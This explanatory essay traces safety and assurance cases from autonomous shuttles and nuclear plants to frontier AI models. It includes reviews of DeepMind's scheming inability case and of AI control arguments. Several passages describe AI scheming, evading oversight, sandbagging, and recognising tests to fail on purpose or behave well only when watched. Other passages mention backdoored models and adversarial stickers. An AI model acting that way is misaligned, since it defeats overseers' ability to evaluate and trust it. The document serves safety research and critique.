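In *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (2019), Bloomfield, Heidy Khlaaf and colleagues argued that a disruptive technology needs a similarly disruptive approach to assurance, and used CAE to look for gaps. Most of the gaps arise because developers use examples as the specification for a learned component, rather than writing down what it should do for every input. Adelard points out in its 2026 characterisation of AI for the nuclear regulator that if engineers could write a full specification, they would probably write an ordinary program instead.

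This weakens the usual evidence in several ways. In ordinary software, engineers can trace a requirement to the code that implements it, and they can test just the edges of a range because they understand what happens in between. A neural network may fail far from any edge, and nobody can identify which of its numerical weights implement "stop for pedestrians". Retraining a network to fix one error changes its behaviour on every input and will probably introduce other errors, so the N/(eT) bound doesn't apply. It's also debatable what would count as one of the N faults.

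The TIGARS project looked for better evidence for assuring autonomous road vehicles. Adelard carried it out with City, two Japanese universities and the company Witz, with funding from a University of York programme and the Department for Transport. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues criticised proofs of pointwise robustness, which show that small changes to one input don't change the network's answer. A proof for one photograph of a street, for example, is little help with all the streets the car will meet. They thought some vision networks might be impossible to verify for the properties that matter, and that route-planning components were more promising.

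Bloomfield and colleagues also looked at the ordinary software around the network, such as the Python programs that developers often use to prepare training data. An error in these programs can affect what the network learns. In 2020 there were no formally based tools for analysing Python code, so the researchers recommended developing some, or rewriting safety-critical programs in a language that engineers can verify. Simulated driving needs its own justification, because developers may have to adjust the car's behaviour to suit the simulator.

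### A safety case for a shuttle

Adelard then wrote safety case templates for Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe them as scaffolding, since the user still has to do the thinking. The templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors, a sensor that uses machine learning, and changes over time. An invented example, a small self-driving shuttle with a camera that detects pedestrians, shows how the requirements template works and how the others connect to it.

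The author starts with the claim that the camera system detects pedestrians reliably enough. A substitution step replaces this with the claim that the system meets a list of requirements. The side-claim is that the list captures reliable detection, and the author divides it into claims that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. A requirement to detect "people within 40 metres" is badly defined if it doesn't say how much of the person must be visible. The list is incomplete if it ignores darkness, and the 40-metre requirement is invalid if the shuttle needs 60 metres to stop.

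Reviewers then add defeaters, for example that nobody considered people pushing bicycles. If the reviewers are right, the author has to add a requirement, with new claims and evidence beneath it. The evidence that the camera meets the requirements comes partly from real and simulated trials and partly from how the developers collected the data and trained and checked the network.

The trials may give statistical confidence in the claim, but the simulator might be unrealistic or the sample of streets too narrow. The template puts these doubts next to the claim so that the remaining confidence can be assessed. Bloomfield and colleagues call this calculation "very much a research topic". In many cases they would address each doubt until they judged it insignificant, which relies on the same expert judgement that the statistics were meant to support.

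The camera will still miss someone eventually, so the case also needs the monitor template, in which three guards monitor the learned component. An environmental guard checks that the shuttle is operating in conditions it was designed for, such as daylight on a mapped route. A health guard looks inside the component for signs of uncertainty. A behaviour guard limits what the shuttle can do, for instance by capping its speed. The author has to show that the guards are good enough together, and that the shuttle can recover safely when one of them intervenes.

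In TIGARS, Bloomfield and colleagues had warned against assuming that different components fail independently. For example, fog could blind both the camera and a guard that uses the same kind of sensor. Guards also don't reduce the road testing needed by much because, as Bishop and colleagues note, nobody can estimate a guard's effectiveness separately from the vehicle it protects.

Adelard tried out parts of the templates at two workshops, where people from the ministry, Dstl, the United States and Germany looked for defeaters. The workshops were useful, but using the templates on a vehicle that needs approval would be a harder test.

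### Adding an attacker

TIGARS also covered security-informed safety, which means including deliberate attacks in the safety analysis. Attacks affect much of the shuttle's case, including the statistics. Failure-free trials support a pfd only if the test demands resemble real ones, and an attacker chooses the demands. A sticker that makes the camera miss a pedestrian might never appear in a million ordinary miles, but an attacker who finds one that works can use it every day. The pfd claim therefore has to exclude attacks explicitly, and the case needs a separate argument to cover them.

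The requirements must also specify how the shuttle should behave when someone interferes with it. The claim that the shuttle runs the same software that was tested needs evidence that nobody can install a false update. The claim about training data needs a record of where the data came from, because someone could have tampered with it. Developers who start from another company's model also have to consider whether it contains a hidden backdoor, which would make it misbehave only in particular circumstances. An intruder may be able to disable the camera and its guards together, so the case needs evidence that they don't share a weak point. Adding different components can make the shuttle less secure, because each one gives an attacker another way in.

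The evidence would include attack tests, access controls and a plan for handling incidents. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend the British specification PAS 11281, which covers security policy, development, defences, incident management and design. They also want engineers to review the hazard analysis periodically and whenever they learn of a new threat or vulnerability. A newly published attack can invalidate a sound safety case even though the shuttle hasn't changed. In 2020 such cases were still new and depended heavily on expert judgement, which was in short supply.

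### AI in nuclear plants

Adelard has also studied AI for ONR, the nuclear regulator. It began in 2020 by reviewing where machine learning would disrupt British nuclear regulation, and reported in June 2021. In 2023, ONR and the industry forum CINIF supported a regulatory sandbox, a trial setting for exploring a technology before anyone applies to use it. Adelard wrote example safety, security and environment cases for the sandbox to find out which parts would be hardest to justify. Its two reports of 4 March 2026 describe the problem and set out a plan for research and regulation.

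In the first report, Adelard concludes that, for all but the simplest uses, an AI component can't currently be shown to be as reliable as conventional software. The industry's two-legged justification doesn't solve this, because good practice in AI development changes too quickly to give much support to the production leg, and independent assessors can do little with a trained model except test it from outside. Adelard therefore analyses the whole "AI-modulated system", which includes the training data, the operators, the connected equipment and the guards. It avoids the usual term "AI-enabled" because that implies the AI is an improvement.

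A licensee can then argue that the plant tolerates any output from the AI, that something else prevents a wrong output from causing harm, or that the AI removes more risk than it adds. A physical stop on a valve might support the first argument, but it wouldn't be enough to justify using AI, since a random number generator behind the same stop would be just as safe. The licensee also has to show that the AI does the job better than a conventional controller.

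Adelard acknowledges that each kind of guard can do little. An environmental guard may have to check whether a picture is bright enough, which is hard to define, so it could be easier to install lamps and a light meter. A health guard usually relies on a confidence score from the AI, and Adelard warns against treating that score as a probability. A behaviour guard can't determine the right answer; if it could, the plant would use it instead of the AI. It can keep the AI within safe limits, but tight limits may remove the benefit of having the AI. Guards work better when there is time to check an answer before using it. For example, an AI that designs components can fail often and still be useful if engineers can reliably recognise a good design.

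When a guard intervenes, it will usually have to hand control to a person, because no conventional backup can do the same task. That person has to notice and understand the problem in time, possibly after months in which the AI was right. Adelard cites the concern that operators can become a "liability sink", blamed for errors they had no real chance of catching.

A system that keeps learning in service is even harder to justify, because the licensee would have to show that every future version is safe. Adelard would allow continuous learning only where the plant can tolerate anything the AI might learn to do. Even a fixed model needs complete retesting after retraining, since changing the order of the training data can change the result.

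Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) proposes starting with uses that have little direct effect on safety, such as predicting maintenance needs or sorting alarms. Safety-related uses that guards can contain would come next, followed by ones that are harder to contain but have a safe state to fall back on. Safety-critical uses would need a strong argument that the benefits outweigh the risks. Adelard recommends developing methods for AI with limited control before attempting full autonomy. It expects AI in control rooms to become justifiable only in the plan's last phase, three to ten years away. It considers the industry still early in the first phase, nearly five years after the original route map.

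The two reports call for research on eleven topics, including guards, training data, the limits of testing, and how operators can detect AI errors. These gaps are real, though Adelard makes its living from this kind of research. One of them affects Adelard's own risk ratings, which depend on how serious a failure would be and how easily someone would notice it, but not on how often the AI fails, because Adelard considers that hard to determine. A licensee who wants to argue that an AI removes more risk than it adds will need at least a rough estimate of how often it fails.

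## Safety cases for frontier AI models

Developers of frontier AI models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models, began to take up the safety case in 2024, mostly without Adelard's involvement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to early papers by Joshua Clymer, Marie Buhl and their colleagues, who argued that a method from nuclear power and aviation could help a developer justify releasing a model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks.

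Clymer and his colleagues distinguished several ways to argue that a model is safe enough. An inability argument is that the model can't cause a given harm. A control argument is that the model could cause the harm, but that the measures around it would prevent this. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm but won't. Early cases were mostly based on inability. This is the simplest claim to make about a weak model, but it becomes harder to defend as models improve.

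Researchers at AISI used Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) for one of the first safety case templates, whose main claim is that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyber misuse. The template divides this into the claims that the model gives no real help with conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches evidence directly to the second claim, without an argument explaining why the evidence supports it. Reviewers later found the same fault in DeepMind's case about scheming, which is also a tree of claims.

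Adelard wrote none of these cases. Its main link to this work is Robin Bloomfield, who has done most of his work on the subject at City St George's, University of London. One exception is Bloomfield and Rushby's *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), which lists him under both City and Adelard. Adelard consultant Robert Stroud also included AI safety cases in a May 2026 talk, *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*.

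### Bloomfield and Rushby's critique

In November 2024, AISI held a conference in Berkeley, California, on developers' safety frameworks. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a contribution to the conference, warns that developers might address the wrong risks, address the right risks with methods that are too weak, or fail to explain their conclusions to the public. The paper organises its criticism around four questions: what is the system, how good does it have to be, how does criticality change development, and how much should we trust it?

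They begin with the system because hazards lie in the environment where people use it. The American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular aircraft. For an AI service, the system includes its users and the way the company distributes updates. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the usual engineering process in eight steps, which for an autopilot would look roughly like this:

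1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather, the crew and the ways sensors fail.
2. State what the autopilot must do, such as hold a set altitude.
3. Look for hazards, such as an uncommanded dive.
4. Write safety requirements, including tolerable failure rates.
5. Check that these requirements deal with every hazard, including any that the safety measures themselves create.
6. Specify how the autopilot will work.
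7. Verify that the specification and the finished system meet the safety requirements.
8. Build an assurance case that all this is enough.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure at step 7. The failures have been at step 5, often because of mistakes in earlier steps. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the software did what its designers asked, but the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor.

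The first five steps all depend on knowing what the system is for. A general-purpose model may answer homework questions, write code for a bank and summarise patients' notes, and its developer can't list the hazards of uses it doesn't know about. An invented fact that could be harmless in a homework answer could be dangerous in a summary of a patient's notes. Companies that build products on the model have to carry out these steps themselves, and its developer can only offer general claims to help them. Steps 6 and 7 are hard because nobody understands in enough detail how a trained network works.

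Developers had responded to the first difficulty by considering worst cases, such as malicious users with very capable models. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that the developers did not explain how they chose these cases and neglected small harms repeated on a vast scale. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend taking representative applications through all eight steps. This seems a sensible way to find out which methods work, though it can't show that a model is safe in applications nobody examined.

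How good a system has to be is partly a political question, since it depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. For the most critical systems, the tolerable rate may be one failure in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers can't reach such rates by applying everyday methods more carefully, and need different methods of development and justification. They also want an assurance case to cover how much harm could follow if the decision it supports were wrong and nobody had noticed yet, and whether that decision could be reversed. For instance, a developer can withdraw a model from its own servers but can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

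Bloomfield and Rushby recommend relying on the model as little as possible. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2025), they argue that testing alone can't give very high confidence, so engineers need a thorough understanding of every critical component. Because engineers lack this understanding of neural networks, they say, the safety argument should rest on simpler guards and several layers of defence. The frameworks they examined in 2024 relied instead on testing and adjusting the model, which they compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse". In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they urge developers to aim for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI".

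As in nuclear plants, a guard helps most where answers are easy to check, which is less often the case when a model gives advice or writes large programs. AISI researchers have since sketched a control safety case, which doesn't assume that the model is trustworthy and so comes closer to what Bloomfield and Rushby want.

### A trial on cyber misuse

Members of an AI governance taskforce run by Arcadia Impact, a British organisation, tried Assurance 2.0 on part of AISI's cyber template. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) filled in the template with a hypothetical plan for responding to a new kind of AI-assisted attack. The developer would detect the attack within one day, revise its safety case within the next five, and take the model offline within one more. The claim that the response takes at most seven days also needs a side-claim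 that there is no delay between the stages.

Counting the side-claims about the evidence, this small fragment has seven parts that need a probability. Barrett, Fox and colleagues gave them illustrative values between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these values gave about 17% confidence in the seven-day claim, while adding up the doubts left no confidence at all. To reach 95% by either method, each part would need about 99.3%. That level of confidence is hard to justify for a forecast that executives will promptly shut down a profitable product, and a full case would have many more parts.

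Barrett, Fox and colleagues also found that Assurance 2.0 doesn't specify how much confidence is enough. It offers confirmation measures for weighing evidence but sets no minimum value for them, and it requires developers to assess the risk of each residual doubt but gives no method for doing so. They presume that the right thresholds depend on the system and the decision. Car and aircraft makers have standards that specify how much rigour a given level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no such standard, so a developer that uses Assurance 2.0 has to choose its own thresholds.

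Residual doubts were another problem. The plan relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack because nobody can test for them in advance. Monitoring might miss some, and to accept that doubt the developer has to estimate the harm from attacks that nobody has yet imagined. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, meaning the ability to recover from any kind of attack.

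To make the probabilities less subjective, they had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play experts and revise their estimates over several rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those from the forecasting site Metaculus. This procedure is also easier for others to repeat than one that relies on a human panel. But the simulated experts probably share many blind spots, and their results on forecasting questions are weak evidence of how well they would judge a safety case.

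### The review of DeepMind's scheming case

Scheming means knowingly and covertly pursuing a goal that the developer did not intend. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) presents DeepMind's argument that its models can't yet cause severe harm by scheming. The paper first appeared in May 2025 and covers Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of DeepMind's leading models.

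According to the argument, a scheming model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight, and the model would need it at the level of the most skilled humans. Situational awareness is the model's ability to reason about itself and where it is running. DeepMind used five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and found no concerning level of either in the models it tested. If both abilities are necessary, a model that lacks either one cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

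A team from the Arcadia taskforce reviewed DeepMind's scheming inability safety case using Assurance 2.0. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports that six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or four person-months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Bloomfield co-wrote the paper and worked on the review's methodology, so the review isn't an independent test of Assurance 2.0, which he helped to invent.

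The reviewers first had trouble working out what DeepMind was claiming. In its diagram, DeepMind says that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which covers far more than scheming. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. "Internal deployment" might have meant use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use.

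It was also unclear whether the case covered only the language model or also the tools, memory and monitors around it. The reviewers described the system themselves as eleven components, and noted that DeepMind's evaluations tested just one of them. This matters because the other components can supply abilities that the model lacks. For example, a model doesn't need to work out where it is running if its instructions include that information.

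They then looked for counter-examples to the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, which DeepMind used to argue that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. Two companies caused severe harm without anyone there having to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

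The CrowdStrike incident refutes DeepMind's claim as written, and it suggests that a saboteur may need only enough stealth to get one bad change accepted. Knight Capital's loss, however, is less than half the reviewers' own threshold, and both incidents were accidents, not examples of scheming. DeepMind could partly answer these two cases by narrowing its claim.

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues judged that the evaluations gave "moderate" support to the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth or situational awareness on DeepMind's own tasks. They judged the support "weak" for the broad claims that it lacked these abilities in real use. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness evaluations tested essentially the same ability, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model could also fail them because it used tools badly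 or stopped too soon.

The reviewers did not publish numerical confirmation measures, because the inputs were subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Two of the reviewers weighed the evidence formally. They found that doing so made them think harder about the evidence, but that the outputs "were not directly useful". They recommend the exercise to other reviewers only if time permits.

The team also wrote three counter-cases to argue that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, without trying to show that severe harm would occur. One concerns the evaluations, where DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The team also doubts that testing from outside could ever give enough confidence for such a serious risk. It cites a failure probability of one in a billion as a typical requirement for such systems. By the usual formula, showing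 this with 99% confidence would take about 4.6 billion tests without failure.

The second counter-case concerns human oversight. AI can act faster than employees and produce more work than people can check, and copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Reviewers also get tired, or come to trust a system that has usually been right. The third is that DeepMind relied only on evidence about the model, whereas aviation and nuclear regulators also expect evidence about how a company developed its product and manages safety.

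This may be too high a standard for the document DeepMind wrote. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research, but they judged it as support for a deployment decision. They also saw only what DeepMind had published, and the company may have kept a hazard analysis and a system description private. They praise DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and say its gaps reflect the state of the field.

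DeepMind had itself already published ten of the 20 defeaters in the reviewers' list, though it hadn't estimated the risk from them or explained why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers noticed many of the faults in their first, unstructured reading, a week after studying the method. Assurance 2.0 clearly helped them organise and develop their criticisms, but without a second team using another method, it's hard to say how many it helped them find.

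### Access and models that recognise tests

A review with better access might reach a firmer conclusion. The closest work Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues know of is by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models in October 2025 and March 2026. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues say their own review differed because they had only limited contact with the developer and because they recommended how others should carry out such reviews.

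With closer contact, the Arcadia team could have rejected the case early and asked DeepMind for its analysis of how harm might occur. Instead, they did much of that analysis themselves. They accept that a developer may have to keep some evidence secret for security or commercial reasons, but they want the developer to disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

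Better access would not remove the problem of models that recognise a test. As an invented example, suppose a model without stealth capabilities fails a stealth test 90% of the time, and a model with them fails 30% of the time when it tries. The model without them is then three times as likely to fail. If the stealthy model recognises the test half the time and fails on purpose whenever it does, its failure rate rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, and the other model is only about 1.4 times as likely to fail. More tests of the same kind won't help much if the stealthy model recognises those too.

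Tests of how a model tends to behave have a similar weakness, because the model may behave well only when it detects that it is being observed. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour. But because it might, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though bad behaviour is still informative.

Recognising a test is also a form of situational awareness, so DeepMind's finding that models in 2025 lacked a concerning level of it does not automatically apply to the models of late 2026. DeepMind had limited its case to immediate successors within four months.

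### Rigour and speed

Feakins and colleagues, who work at the University of York, think that AI developers use the term "safety case" but follow little of the practice behind it. Developers typically finish a model, test it and then argue that it is safe because they found nothing seriously wrong. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards before training and to maintain the safety case until they retire the model. For example, a developer worried about biological weapons might change the training data as well as test the finished model.

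Ibrahim Habli, one of the three, had already set out a broader approach with John McDermid and other York colleagues in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity. An integrated case connects the technical and social parts of the argument so people can trace who is responsible for what. A grounded case follows established safety practice, in which the evidence required depends on the context and size of the risk. Like Bloomfield and Rushby, the York researchers start from the whole system, so they face the same difficulty with a model that has no fixed use.

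Developers can reply that this much rigour may be unattainable for systems nobody fully understands, or may take too long. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if very capable AI arrives soon. Feakins and colleagues report that he also thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and would rather see developers concentrate on collecting evidence. They answer that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. That is a good answer to the complaint about bias, but it doesn't address the concern that the work may take too long.

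The time that review takes is a serious problem. The Arcadia team took three months to complete one round of comments on a case that DeepMind expected to hold for about four. If DeepMind had replied and the team had reviewed the changes, the case might have expired before the review was finished. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend more automation, so that new test results feed directly into the case, though they admit that some of the tools are immature. A developer could also reuse the parts of a case that concern access controls, monitoring and shutdown, because these change less than the model does. Someone would still have to check that each new model can't get past the controls that contained the old one.
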